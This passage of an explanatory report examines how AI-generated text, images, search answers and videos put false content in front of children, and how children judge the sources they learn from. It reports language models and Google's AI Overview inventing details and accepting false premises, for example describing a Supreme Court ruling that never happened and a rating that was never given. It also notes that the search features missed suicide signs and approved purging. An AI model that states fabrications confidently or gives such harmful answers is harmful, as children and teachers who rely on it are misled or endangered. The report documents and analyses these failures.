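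Neither of these studies scored whether the answers were correct. *EDUADAPT* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, October 2025) came closer, with 47,734 science questions and answers labelled by American school grade. The researchers started from Wikipedia articles in nine subjects, including biology, physics, geography and medicine. A language model sorted the passages by reading level and classed only about 14% as suitable for grades 1 to 5, roughly ages 6 to 11. A model then wrote about 166,000 questions with answers from the sorted passages, with separate instructions for each grade group. It rated its own work from 1 to 10 on language, fit with the grade, relevance, clarity and fit with the subject, and the researchers kept only items that scored at least 8 on all five.

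Three paid reviewers with experience of educational content checked 1,000 of the test questions on the same criteria. They rated the questions for grades 1 and 2 lowest, at 7.7 on average, and the average rose steadily to 8.9 for grades 9 to 12. The five criteria do not include factual accuracy, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

The models tested were small and open, meaning anyone can download them. They had between 1.5 and 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model received the pupil's grade level along with the question. Three larger models scored the written answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the reference answers. For five of the nine models, the table shows the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly and the average score for written answers.

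| Model | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–8 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 41%, 4.0 | 37%, 4.8 | 50%, 4.8 | 61%, 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64%, 5.4 | 68%, 6.4 | 75%, 7.2 | 80%, 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92%, 5.8 | 84%, 6.6 | 74%, 7.1 | 84%, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83%, 6.2 | 84%, 6.9 | 79%, 7.5 | 86%, 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86%, 6.2 | 86%, 7.1 | 81%, 7.7 | 86%, 8.4 |

Naeem and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on the early grades. This was true of all nine models for written answers, but not of the better models for multiple choice. Mistral Small did as well on grades 1 and 2 as on grades 9 to 12, and Qwen2.5 7B did best on the youngest pupils' questions. These models could usually pick the correct answer for a six-year-old but had more trouble writing a good one. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because reviewers rated the early-grade questions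 lower. The written scores also combine accuracy with suitability, so a score of 6.2 out of 10 doesn't mean 62% of the answers were right.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 60 responses, 20 each from Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Small 24B, with five per model at each grade level. Gemma's answers were often clear but made up, and many of its mistakes for grades 1 and 2 were on simple recall questions. Llama's answers for the same grades were lively and suited the age group, but they left things out and added imaginative but untrue details. Mistral Small used simple, suitable language for grades 1 to 5, but it hallucinated frequently and drifted from the short point in the reference answer. Its accuracy was more acceptable for grades 6 to 8, but those answers explained too much.

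Five answers per model and level are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, many of the wrong answers were written in a style that suited the age group, so a teacher checking a worksheet can't judge its accuracy by its friendly, simple sentences. BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are, was no better as a guide, often giving more than 90% to answers that were wrong or unsuitable for the grade.

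The friendly details may be part of the cause, since every extra detail in a story about a raindrop called Ruby is another statement that could be false. Joshi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add children playing in the park to its elementary explanations, and they instructed it to leave out ornamental words.

### Less common languages

Most of these results concern English, the language for which developers have by far the most training text. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 54 questions from middle- and high-school subjects in twelve languages. Bilingual people marked the answers in four of the languages. They looked for expected keywords and separately rated how much of each answer was incorrect, from 1 for no errors to 3 for a clearly wrong answer.

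The smaller model's answers contained 94% of the keywords in English, 51% in Hindi and 27% in Hebrew. Their incorrectness rating was 1.04 in English and 1.93 in Hebrew, so a typical Hebrew answer contained some false information. The larger model's answers were better, with 97% of the keywords in English, 87% in Persian, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew. Their incorrectness rating in Persian was 1.06, about the same as in English, but in Hebrew it was still 1.44.

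The separate rating is important because keywords alone don't show that an answer is right. For the question about what causes the seasons, Berman and colleagues looked for "tilt" and "axis", but an answer could contain both words and still give the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause, as the answer key on winter did. They counted keywords by computer across all twelve languages, partly after machine translation, and found moderately more of them in languages with more speakers. The questions were for older pupils, but a model that misses basic facts in Hebrew at that level is unlikely to do better when it also has to write for a seven-year-old.

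Asking for the answer in English does little to improve accuracy. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on facts about Nigeria. Accuracy was higher in languages with more Wikipedia articles, though Nigerian Pidgin, which resembles English, scored well above that trend. When the questions stayed in a Nigerian language but the answers could be in English, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for Pidgin, Hausa and Igbo and rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá. The paper concludes that the models lack the facts. The comparison shows that writing in Yorùbá was not the obstacle, but the models could also have misinterpreted the Yorùbá questions.

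Few tests of late-2025 and 2026 models cover primary-school content. Researchers recorded a model's accuracy in a robot study in Hertfordshire, and others audited AI tutoring messages for errors, but a broad test of current models on ordinary primary science or history is hard to find. The largest recent test, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, November 2026), covers early literacy. It reports results for about 120 models on what a teacher of reading needs to know about a language. One question is how many sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha" (the answer is one). A language model drafted the questions from curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books, and experts reviewed all of them. The final sets have 137 questions about English, based on British materials, and 135 about Kiswahili, based on Kenyan ones.

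The leading models got more than 90% right in both languages, and the best reached 99%. The experts thought a trained Kiswahili teacher would score about 80 to 90%, although no teachers took the test. Small models did far worse, especially in Kiswahili. The best one that could run on a phone or tablet, Qwen3.5 9B, got 92% in English but only 52% in Kiswahili. Models of that size averaged 47% in English and 24% in Kiswahili. A rural school without reliable internet would have to use one of these small models.

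The scores understate how often the models would be right on everyday questions, because Lelièvre and colleagues discarded every question that all ten models in a trial got right, including 217 of the 377 English ones. But the test was easier in one respect, because its questions about Kiswahili were in English. It also tests only whether a model can answer factual questions about spelling, grammar and word meanings, not whether it can apply those facts. A model could correctly answer that "dh" is one sound and still put a word containing it in a passage for pupils who haven't learned that sound. Tests of that skill are still in development.

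### Reading passages for beginners

Passages for beginning readers have to meet a stricter limit than a general reading level. A decodable text uses mainly words that pupils can sound out from letters they have already learned, plus a few common words they know by sight. Pupils who have learned *s*, *a*, *t*, *p*, *i* and *n* can read "Pat sat in a tin" but not "Pat sat in a chair", because they have not yet learned *ch* or *air*. Teachers often struggle to find enough of these texts. *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how some teachers now produce them with general chatbots or with tools from educational publishers.

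General chatbots have a poor record of writing at primary pupils' reading level. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) describes research at the University of Texas at Austin in which six AI tools produced decodable texts that were often too difficult or sounded unnatural. *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, in the same study, passages requested at third-grade and ninth-grade level were both several grades too hard. When Julie Highsmith, a first-grade teacher in Florida, and her colleagues asked chatbots for passages on particular letter patterns, they got words with patterns their pupils had not yet mastered.

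Length is another problem, because each extra sentence adds words that a beginner may be unable to read. *How to Create Custom Decodable Texts in Minutes*, a guide from the American teachers' organisation ASCD, gives an example in which a rambling story about a heavy cat is cut to "My mom got me a fat cat!"

Science passages show the same tendency. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Generating Expository Elementary Science Text*, presented in April 2026, examined 24 texts from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. The topics were sound waves for first grade, tornadoes for third grade and the solar system for fifth grade. Every model wrote more than requested, Gemini by 46 to 67%, and none produced a suitable first-grade text. All except Claude used far more academic vocabulary than is normal for the grade. The researchers measured the difficulty of the language and the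 quality of the pictures, but did not check whether the texts were factually accurate.

Those four models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The lead researcher of the Texas study, Linling Shen, told Schwartz that newer models match the requested level more accurately. She still gives them a long list of requirements, such as how often particular words should appear and which need a definition. The prompt "Give me a grade-level text" works much less well on its own.

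Companies also sell tools specifically for decodable texts. *AI-Generated Decodable Texts*, from the same April 2026 conference, scored texts from Ello, LitLab and Project Read on 24 criteria. The texts did better on letters and sounds than on meaning. They often included long words, and words with several meanings, without help for the reader. They also grouped sounds broadly, for instance under "long vowels", although a class might have learned only one spelling of one long vowel. The criteria cover vocabulary, comprehension, cultural relevance and how the tool selects texts, but again not factual accuracy.

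Many beginners' passages are about real animals, weather or places, where accuracy matters more than it does in a story about a fat cat. With only a limited set of letters to use, a writer, human or machine, can end up choosing a false word because it fits. A class that can read *sh* and *th* could read "A crab is a fish with a shell." The accurate word, "crustacean", is much too hard for them, and even "animal" is too hard for many. "A crab is not a fish, but it has a shell" is true, and it adds only the letters *n*, *o*, *t*, *u* and *h*, which pupils normally learn before *sh* and *th*.

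## How false text, maps and videos reach children

A false sentence such as "A crab is a fish with a shell" can reach children through schools, publishers, search companies and video channels. These differ in how many people see the material before a child does. Several people see a printed booklet first, but a search summary may reach a child before anyone else has seen it, because a program writes it after the child types the question.

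### A planner in Louisville

In August 2026, pupils at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, received printed homework planners. A map of the United States in the planners labeled Kentucky "Venecky", Louisiana "Lookoong", Illinois "Vitoiis" and South Carolina "Sorth Cuanto", according to Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026). Other reference pages misidentified planets and had a nonsensical periodic table and an unreadable chart of the phases of the moon.

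One pupil noticed a mistake within a day. His mother, Stacey Morris, told the local television station WDRB that he came home and asked whether she knew they lived in Venecky, and she contacted the school. Schanie's *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* was WDRB's first report on the errors. Administrators warned teachers that there were a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told pupils to tear out those nine leaves before taking the planners home. Families pay a $10 annual fee for the planners.

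The first reports did not identify who had made the planner. According to records described in Schanie's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* (WDRB, 21 August), the school had designed it itself. Farnsley was one of only three schools in the district that printed their own planners.

Since the school produced the planner itself, its staff were probably the only real check on the pages before pupils saw them. A spellchecker would flag "Venecky" in typed text, but it doesn't normally read words in a picture.

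The district had not confirmed that anyone used AI, and WDRB still used "seemingly" in its second headline, but the misspellings are fairly strong evidence. A hurried typist might write "Kentuky" or leave the last letter off Illinois. A typing error doesn't explain "Venecky", which is about the right length but keeps only the "en" and "cky" of Kentucky. It looks as if someone who couldn't read had copied the word's outline, and image generators do something quite similar.

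### Why image generators misspell labels

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, a typical generator starts from random dots and alters them in many small steps, each of which brings the result closer to what pictures with a similar caption look like. It can do this without looking up how to spell a word such as "Kentucky". It learns lettering much as it learns leaves or bricks, as a kind of shape that belongs in certain places. Small errors matter more in lettering, because one extra stroke can turn an *F* into an *E*, while a leaf can vary a good deal and still look like a leaf.

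Image generators learn little about spelling from their training captions. A map may be captioned "map of the United States", without the fifty state names, so the generator has few examples that link each name to how it looks on the page. People who ask for a new map usually leave the names out too. Small print is especially difficult because many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which easily loses thin strokes.

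A map or table also has many entries that a generator can get wrong. If each label on a map of the fifty states has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% per label, it is about 61%. A periodic table is more likely to contain an error because it has 118 elements, each with a name, a symbol and a number. Even if each of those 354 items has a 99% chance of being right, only about 3% of such tables would be free of errors.

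A program that draws maps from a database avoids this problem, because it copies each name from a list and places it at stored coordinates. Newer image generators also spell much better than those of a few years ago, but they can still print the wrong word, which pupils are less likely to notice than a misspelling. A pupil in Louisville can see that "Venecky" is wrong, but few eleven-year-olds would notice "Neptune" printed under a picture of Uranus. In a periodic table, "P" looks like a sensible symbol for potassium, but it stands for phosphorus, and potassium is K. The planner's misidentified planets were probably a greater risk to pupils' knowledge than its map.

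Such pages get through partly because they look finished. Before image generators, a clean map with even colouring and tidy lettering took hours of skilled work, and a person who spent those hours usually got the names right, so readers could reasonably take a polished look as a sign of care. A generator produces the same look in seconds, whether or not the content is right. The outline of the country may well be correct, since it looks much the same on every map in the training data, and a correct outline makes the labels seem more trustworthy.

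People also consult maps and tables one item at a time, rather than reading them through as they would prose. A teacher who flicks through a planner sees that it has a periodic table but has no reason to read all 118 squares.

### Houston classwork and Kenyan manuscripts

Fewer people handle classwork than a printed planner before it reaches children, and often only the teacher does. In September 2026, the Houston radio station KTRH reported complaints from parents in the city's school district. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) describes a map with misspelled or made-up places, characters whose names changed mid-story, and an illustration of animals that did not look quite right.

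KTRH summarised another report without identifying it. Its story does not name a school, a grade or an AI tool, and it includes no reply from the district. The errors parents found are visible on the page, but the claim that a program made them is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the map, because a person who copies place names from an atlas may misspell some but has little reason to invent others. A character whose name changes is weaker evidence. Language models can make this error in longer texts, but so can people who rewrite an old worksheet and miss a name.

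The changing names also fall outside most definitions of false content, since a made-up story has no facts to get wrong. But they can still cause problems in a reading exercise. If Maria becomes Marta in the third paragraph, the question "Who found the dog?" may have two defensible answers, and the answer key will list only one.

*Publishers sound alarm over AI-generated textbooks*, by Gentrix Osano in the newspaper The Standard, reports that publishers in Kenya say they increasingly encounter authors who rely on AI tools to generate content. Their account doesn't establish that any particular textbook contains a false statement, or how many manuscripts are affected, and publishers have a commercial interest in authors who do their own writing. An editor normally checks a textbook before it reaches pupils, which may not have happened with Houston's worksheets. However, an error the editor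 misses reaches every school that buys the book and may stay in use for years, while a teacher can replace a worksheet the next day.

### Search answers

Google Search shows children AI-written answers in two places. AI Overview appears automatically above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a chatbot that a user has to open. In both, after Google retrieves web pages, a language model writes an answer from them, and no teacher or editor reads the answer before the child does.

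Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, testers from Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from test accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. A parent account supervised only the 11-year-old's account. The testers found no meaningful difference between the two accounts and combined the results. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) gave the two features its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

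Common Sense Media gave that rating mainly because of severe harms rather than false facts. It does so whenever a severe harm occurs often enough, however well a product does otherwise. The severe harms here included missed signs that a child was suicidal, approval of purging, and instructions for making deepfakes. Common Sense Media also objected that neither parents nor schools can switch the features off. Google's features got the next rating up, "High Risk", on the two principles that cover accuracy, effectiveness and trustworthiness, and Common Sense Media says that they usually work.

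Its figures for accuracy are as follows.

| | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office | 85–90% right | 90–100% right |
| News from the preceding days | about 75% fully accurate | about 75% fully accurate |
| Questions with a false premise | about 50% rejected | about 80% rejected |
| Questions on social bias that often have no answer (BBQ, out of 5) | 2.02 | 1.45 |

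If thirty pupils each looked up a different fact about an office-holder, sports record or product version and read the AI Overview, three to five of them would read something wrong. There is no equivalent figure for primary-school facts, such as the number of legs on a spider. For history questions, 92% of answers were at least adequate, meaning they had most of the expected content and no serious misrepresentation.

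When the features got current events wrong, they usually had the right general subject and the wrong details. Asked who was first on Billboard's ranking of musicians, AI Overview named Taylor Swift and added that it was her first week at the top. She was not first that week, and she holds the record for the most weeks there. Common Sense Media attributes the error to a mix-up between this chart and the one for songs. Klein's *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (2026) reports that Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI assessments, suggested to Education Week another cause, that Swift may be overrepresented in the data. Facts that change every week can go wrong even when the training text mentions the person often.

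The results for questions with false premises are the most worrying for schoolwork. Testers asked about a Supreme Court ruling on pupils' data privacy "last Thursday", when there had been none. AI Overview described a unanimous decision, named a defendant and summarised what the court had held. It also invented a Common Sense Media rating for a Snapchat feature that the organisation had never assessed. Few eleven-year-olds will ask about the Supreme Court, but a question based on a mistake about a local bridge poses a similar problem, because there may be no web page that contradicts the mistake.

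AI Mode rejected far more false premises than the other feature but did worse on BBQ, a test of social bias. Both features usually answered the test's unanswerable questions with a stereotype and gave reasons for it.

Of the history questions that testers repeated word for word, 43% produced materially different answers. The answers could differ in depth or perspective as well as accuracy, so this widely reported figure is not an error rate. For "who created the first accurate world map", one answer focused on European mapmakers and another included mapmakers from elsewhere, and the question arguably has no single right answer. Some omissions also recurred across runs. Most answers to 36 searches about Rosalind Franklin correctly described her X-ray work on DNA, but only one mentioned systemic reasons she did not receive credit, so a child who read the others might conclude that she was merely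 unlucky.

The variation in search answers matters more for checking than for accuracy. A teacher can try a search the evening before a lesson and get a good answer, but still not know what her pupils read the next morning. Everyone with the planner had the same wrong map, and one boy's joke was enough to alert the school. A bad search answer may reach only one child in a class, so nobody else would have a chance to notice the error.

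The links beside AI answers help, but less than they appear to. Common Sense Media audited more than 2,100 of them and found that about 30% led to high-quality sources such as government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research, while 29% led to Facebook posts, Reddit threads, YouTube clips and other pages without an editor. All the links had the same formatting. A link shows only that the program consulted the page, which may not support the sentence next to it. In 2023, a child who asked how long to wait before swimming saw several pages that disagreed. A summary can turn that disagreement into one confident sentence, because it is most likely to keep the points that many sources repeat.

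Google rejected the findings. It told PBS that the assessment used "ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people search, and Google said it could not reproduce many of the responses, as reported in Grabenstein's *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (2026). It told Klein that its own tests gave better answers. Google also pointed out that parents can turn Search off, but that means losing the whole search engine. A user can select a "Web" filter to see only links, but only after the AI Overview has appeared.

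Google's first objection has some merit. Testers wrote the false-premise questions to trick the program, so the 50% failure rate on them doesn't show how often children's searches go wrong. The second objection is weaker, because the testers reported that answers change from one search to the next, so a failure to reproduce one of them is to be expected. This variation does prevent outsiders from settling individual cases. Google could help by publishing accuracy figures for children's accounts, but according to Common Sense Media it publishes none. The Common Sense Media institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from makers of technologies it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

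### Videos sold as educational

YouTube shows young children videos that nobody at their school has chosen. Some come from channels that call themselves educational and make their videos with AI. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, mostly Shorts, the vertical clips that play one after another. Over several weeks, its reporters watched popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They looked for YouTube's AI labels and for visual faults, and used an AI detector as a further check.

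Lajka reports in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* that in a single session, more than 40% of the clips shown after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. This figure doesn't measure how many clips made false statements. The Times found that some of the videos were full of misinformation, but did not publish a count.

Whether a strange picture is misinformation depends on whether the video offers to teach something. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Children's stories have long included talking trains and flying elephants, and a three-year-old who knows the song may find the horse funny. The same horse would be misinformation in a video about how animals are born. These channels often say in their titles and descriptions that their videos teach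 something.

Sullivan's *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026), an investigation for the education news site The 74 and the magazine Mother Jones, describes clearer errors. The subtitles of a song about the fifty states include "Ribio Island", "Conmecticut", "Oklolodia" and "Louggisslia". A video about vowels shows consonants, and letters on screen do not match the ones in the soundtrack. In a video about the continents, the compass has unreadable symbols in place of N, S, E and W.

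In the song about the states, the voice correctly sings "Louisiana" while the subtitle reads "Louggisslia". The error is again in the lettering, as it was in Louisville. A child too young to read will learn the right name from the song, but a seven-year-old who follows the words to practise reading will see the wrong one. In a song about riding in a car, the mistake is sung, so even a toddler can hear it. The singers explain that "Red means stop, and green means right".

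The car song's pictures are worse than its words, showing two cartoon children riding in the front without seatbelts and later walking down the middle of a road with cars behind them. Carla Engelbrecht, a former developer for Sesame Street and PBS Kids, showed Sullivan other unsafe examples. In one, a baby swallows whole grapes, which can choke an infant, and eats honey, which can cause infant botulism. In another, a teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic. Each of these videos presents something dangerous as normal, though none states a false fact. Engelbrecht searched for bad videos and is developing a tool to detect them, so her collection shows that they exist but not how common they are.

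A parent who watches only the start of a video can easily miss errors, which sometimes come halfway through. Stone's *AI Videos Are Warping Early Learning, Teachers Say* (2026) describes a video about counting and colours in which a school bus bursts into flames after 13 seconds.

The number of videos makes checking even harder. The channel behind the car song, Jo Jo Funland, posted more than 10,000 in its first seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street has published about 3,900 on YouTube in twenty years. Another channel, Bright Tunes, posted nearly 5,500 AI-generated videos in less than a year, at least 15 a day. If each of Jo Jo Funland's videos lasted only 30 seconds, a person would need 25 minutes a day just to watch the new ones.

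However, the number of uploads is a poor measure of what children see. Many AI videos for children have millions of views, but the car song had almost 50,000 plays in five months, a modest number for YouTube. A channel with thousands of videos may have many that hardly anyone watches. A better measure would be the share of children's viewing time spent on videos with errors. YouTube could calculate the viewing time, but someone would have to check the videos for errors.

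The people who make the videos are often anonymous. Sullivan describes creators who use AI to write the script, produce the video and publish it automatically, so a video can be published without anyone having watched it. Lajka found one creator willing to talk, Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who taught herself to use the tools and now makes AI videos for children full time. She said that other children's programmes rely on visual effects too. Her case shows that some people in this business care about children, but good intentions don't prevent mistakes such as wrong subtitles.

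The remaining check was YouTube, which acted mainly on examples that reporters sent. After the Times shared five channels, YouTube stopped them from earning advertising money and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its separate app for younger children. It also removed three realistic AI videos from that app. After Sullivan's investigation, it terminated seven channels, one of them for spam. She had found none of her examples on YouTube Kids. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI in realistic videos but not in animated ones, so an AI cartoon about the fifty states needs no label. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reports that in April 2026 more than 200 organisations and experts, including the American Federation of Teachers, sent YouTube and Google an open letter asking them to crack down on AI videos for children.

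### From generated pages to new material

A false video or worksheet can also become a source for other material. For example, a teacher might post an AI-made worksheet that says the Romans built the Georgian bridge in her village. A search engine's AI summary might then repeat the claim to a pupil elsewhere, and a chatbot with web access might include it in the answer key to a local-history quiz for another teacher. The worksheet would then appear to have two confirmations, although both were based on it.

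This can happen much faster than the feedback loop Shao describes, in which AI-generated errors enter the training data of later models. A search tool can use a page as soon as the search engine has indexed it, without anyone training a new model. Google produced its summary of the April Fool's story about microscopic bees in roughly this way. The source was a deliberate joke rather than a model's mistake, but retrieval works the same way for both.

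The available figures cover parts of this loop. Reporters who counted the output of a few video channels found that one person can add thousands of generated items to the web in a year. Common Sense Media found that 29% of the links it audited, or roughly 600, led to platforms where users post their own material, including YouTube, where those channels publish. It did not record how many of the linked pages or videos were AI-generated, or how many were wrong. The 29% can't be used to estimate either number, because it includes a Reddit post by a geologist and leaves out an AI-written article on a company's website.

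Even less evidence supports the last step, from a search answer to new school material. No report on the Farnsley planner or the Houston classwork traces an error to a generated web page, and an image generator could have produced both maps without a false source. No one seems to have measured the complete loop for school material.

False pages are likely to matter most for obscure subjects. Thousands of correct pages cover Edison and the telephone, so a search tool that favours widely repeated claims will probably get the answer right despite a false one. There may be no correct pages about a village bridge. The usual advice to compare several sources also helps less there, since the other sources may be copies of the false page.

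Invented names such as "Louggisslia" would be good for tracing how errors spread. Hardly anyone would write that word independently, so a researcher could track it by searching new web pages, search summaries and worksheet-sharing sites every month. Most errors can't be traced this way. If a new worksheet says that the Romans built the bridge, the claim could have come from the first worksheet, from a model's guess, or from a villager who has always believed it.

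## Why false explanations can do more harm to young learners

Many people assume that a false explanation does more harm to a seven-year-old than to an adult. They may be right, but this depends on three other assumptions: that children trust machines too readily, know too little to notice mistakes, and hold on to what they learn first. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with robots and made-up words, or from adults studying statistics.

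### Whom children believe

Psychologists call children's tendency to learn from some sources and not others "selective trust". In the usual experiment, a child watches one person name familiar objects correctly and another make obvious mistakes, such as calling a ball a dog. Each person then uses the same made-up word for a different unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asks the child which object the word belongs to. From about age four, children usually choose the object named by the person who was right before.

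In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) changed the order to test whether children can also reconsider something they have already heard. Forty-two five-year-olds first watched videos of two women who disagreed about which of two objects was a "Mido". The women named familiar things only afterwards. One named them correctly, while the other called a baby a car and an apple a house. When the experimenter asked for the Mido, 69% of the children chose the accurate woman's object, and 74% did so when the experimenter asked again with neither woman in view. Of the 29 children who chose her object the first time, 16 gave the women's reliability as their reason.

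Young children also consider a robot's mistakes when deciding whether to believe it. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes an experiment by Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin, of Singapore University of Technology and Design, with preschoolers aged 3 to 5. Each child met a person or a small humanoid robot that named objects either correctly or incorrectly. Children accepted new information from both accurate robots and accurate people. Those under about four and a half were more willing to believe an inaccurate person than an inaccurate robot, while older children tended to reject information from both.

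These preschoolers did not automatically trust the machine, but *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The researchers interviewed 310 American children aged 4 to 6 over Zoom. In one experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child, and in a second, 167 chose between a voice assistant and a teacher. The assistant was Alexa, Siri or Google Home, whichever the child knew best. For each of five science topics, such as how fish breathe under water, the experimenter asked which source the child would go to, then read out an explanation from each and asked which the child liked.

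One explanation in each pair was circular, meaning that it mostly repeated the question. For the fish, the circular one was that they breathe under water and don't live on land. The better one was that they take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it. The assistant always gave the better explanation to about half of the children, and the person always gave it to the others.

In both experiments, children preferred to ask the assistant, and preferred its explanations, more often than chance would predict. Most children judged it good at explaining even when its explanations were circular.

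Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. The first experiment fits this fairly well, since the number of children who mostly sided with the assistant did not differ significantly with the quality of its answers. The second fits less well, because more children sided with the assistant when it gave the better explanations than when the teacher did. When the teacher gave them, the children split about evenly over who was better at answering science questions. Some of the circular explanations were also not that bad. For example, a four-year-old can learn something true and useful about speed from the explanation that aeroplanes fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air.

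The comparison also favoured the assistant for reasons unrelated to science. The child knew the device, but the teacher was an unnamed person in a picture. The experimenter also introduced the devices as speakers that "can answer your questions", which is close to a recommendation. A child who prefers Alexa to a stranger may still prefer her own teacher. Haber and colleagues report that six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, but the uncertainty range in their table includes no difference.

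A voice assistant of this kind isn't necessarily a language model, and the researchers wrote all of the explanations themselves, none of which were meant to be false. The results therefore show whom young children turn to first, but not whether they would believe a false answer.

The Singapore result is compatible with this one because it concerns trust after mistakes, and the American children never caught the assistant making one. A child could trust Alexa more than a teacher at first, then stop as soon as it called a ball a dog.

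A child may get no warning that a language model is unreliable. To learn that a source is unreliable, a child has to recognise some of its errors, so experimenters use familiar things such as balls, babies and apples. Current models are almost always right about these, and about most other facts a child can check. They are more likely to be wrong about obscure subjects, such as a village bridge. A child who tests a model on what she knows will find it reliable, and may then believe what it says about the bridge.

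A child who trusts an AI model on rare facts because it gets common ones right would be overtrusting it, which means accepting its statements more often than its accuracy warrants. She would be reasoning much as she does about people. Someone who names familiar objects correctly is probably a better guide to unfamiliar ones than someone who calls a ball a dog. The same inference works less well for a model, because its accuracy on common facts is a much weaker sign of its accuracy on rare ones.

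### Obvious errors and hidden ones

Readers usually notice a false statement because it conflicts with something else they know or have just read. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) helps separate errors that are easy to notice from errors that are not. The study examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 university students after a practice statistics exam in Munich in January 2024. Although the lecturers had supplied correct solutions, about 7% of the feedback contained an error.

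Some errors were easy to see. The model rejected an answer of 0.30 euros because the solution gave 30 cents, and it added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs. Others looked like ordinary teaching. One exam question recorded whether a household had any children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Thirty pieces of feedback described this as the number of children, which changes what the statistical result means. Eight more explained ordinal variables, whose values have an order, as school grades do, in a misleading way, mixing them up with variables whose values are only names, such as colours.

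Herklotz and colleagues expect errors that students miss to do more harm than errors they notice. They suggest that a student who confidently notices an error may even learn from it, while a convincing but wrong explanation "silently" introduces a false idea. This is plausible, but they did not measure what the students learned from either kind of error.

Whether an error is easy to miss also depends on what the reader already knows. Almost anyone would notice a fish in a table of cats and dogs, but only someone who already understands ordinal variables, and so doesn't need them explained, would notice a bad explanation of them. Primary pupils have the same problem with much simpler material, such as the names of the planets.

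Some false explanations are even harder to notice because they agree with what a child already thinks. One example is the answer key's explanation that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes winter. A child who has stood near a fire knows that it feels warmer up close, so the explanation seems to fit her experience. An adult might remember that Australia has summer in December, which distance can't explain, but a seven-year-old who hasn't learned this has no way to challenge the explanation.

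Age is therefore partly a proxy for knowledge. A nine-year-old who loves dinosaurs may notice a mistake about Triceratops that her teacher misses, and an adult who is new to statistics may be as helpless as the Munich first-years. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) gives another reason to worry about younger pupils. It says the danger of accepting a chatbot's output uncritically is "likely to be sharper" for them because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. A child may not notice that she hasn't understood something, let alone ask whether the text is to blame. However, the paper is a conceptual analysis, and this claim is an expectation, not a finding.

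### First-learned and repeated statements

A false explanation does little harm if a child drops it as soon as someone corrects it. Experiments with made-up words give mixed evidence on whether children do this. Schütte and colleagues describe research by Scofield and Behrend in which four-year-olds heard one speaker use a made-up word for one of two unfamiliar objects. All the children accepted this name. The speaker then misnamed familiar objects, and a second, accurate speaker used the made-up word for the other object. Half of the children changed their answer, and the rest kept the one they had learned first.

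This looks like persistence, but Schütte and colleagues point out that it could also be guessing, since confused children would also split about evenly once both objects had been given the same name. The five-year-olds in their own study did better, but they were older and had heard two conflicting claims from the beginning. That gave them a reason to keep an open mind, which the four-year-olds lacked when they heard the first speaker. A worksheet is more like the first speaker, because it normally gives one explanation with no sign that anyone disagrees.

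Both experiments also lasted only minutes and concerned words unconnected to anything else. At school, a false explanation can become part of later lessons. A child who believes that distance from the Sun causes winter can use that belief to work out which planets are cold, and she will often be right, because planets further out tend to be colder. Each right answer gives her another reason to keep the belief. When a teacher later explains the tilt of the Earth, the child may accept the new explanation without giving up the old one.

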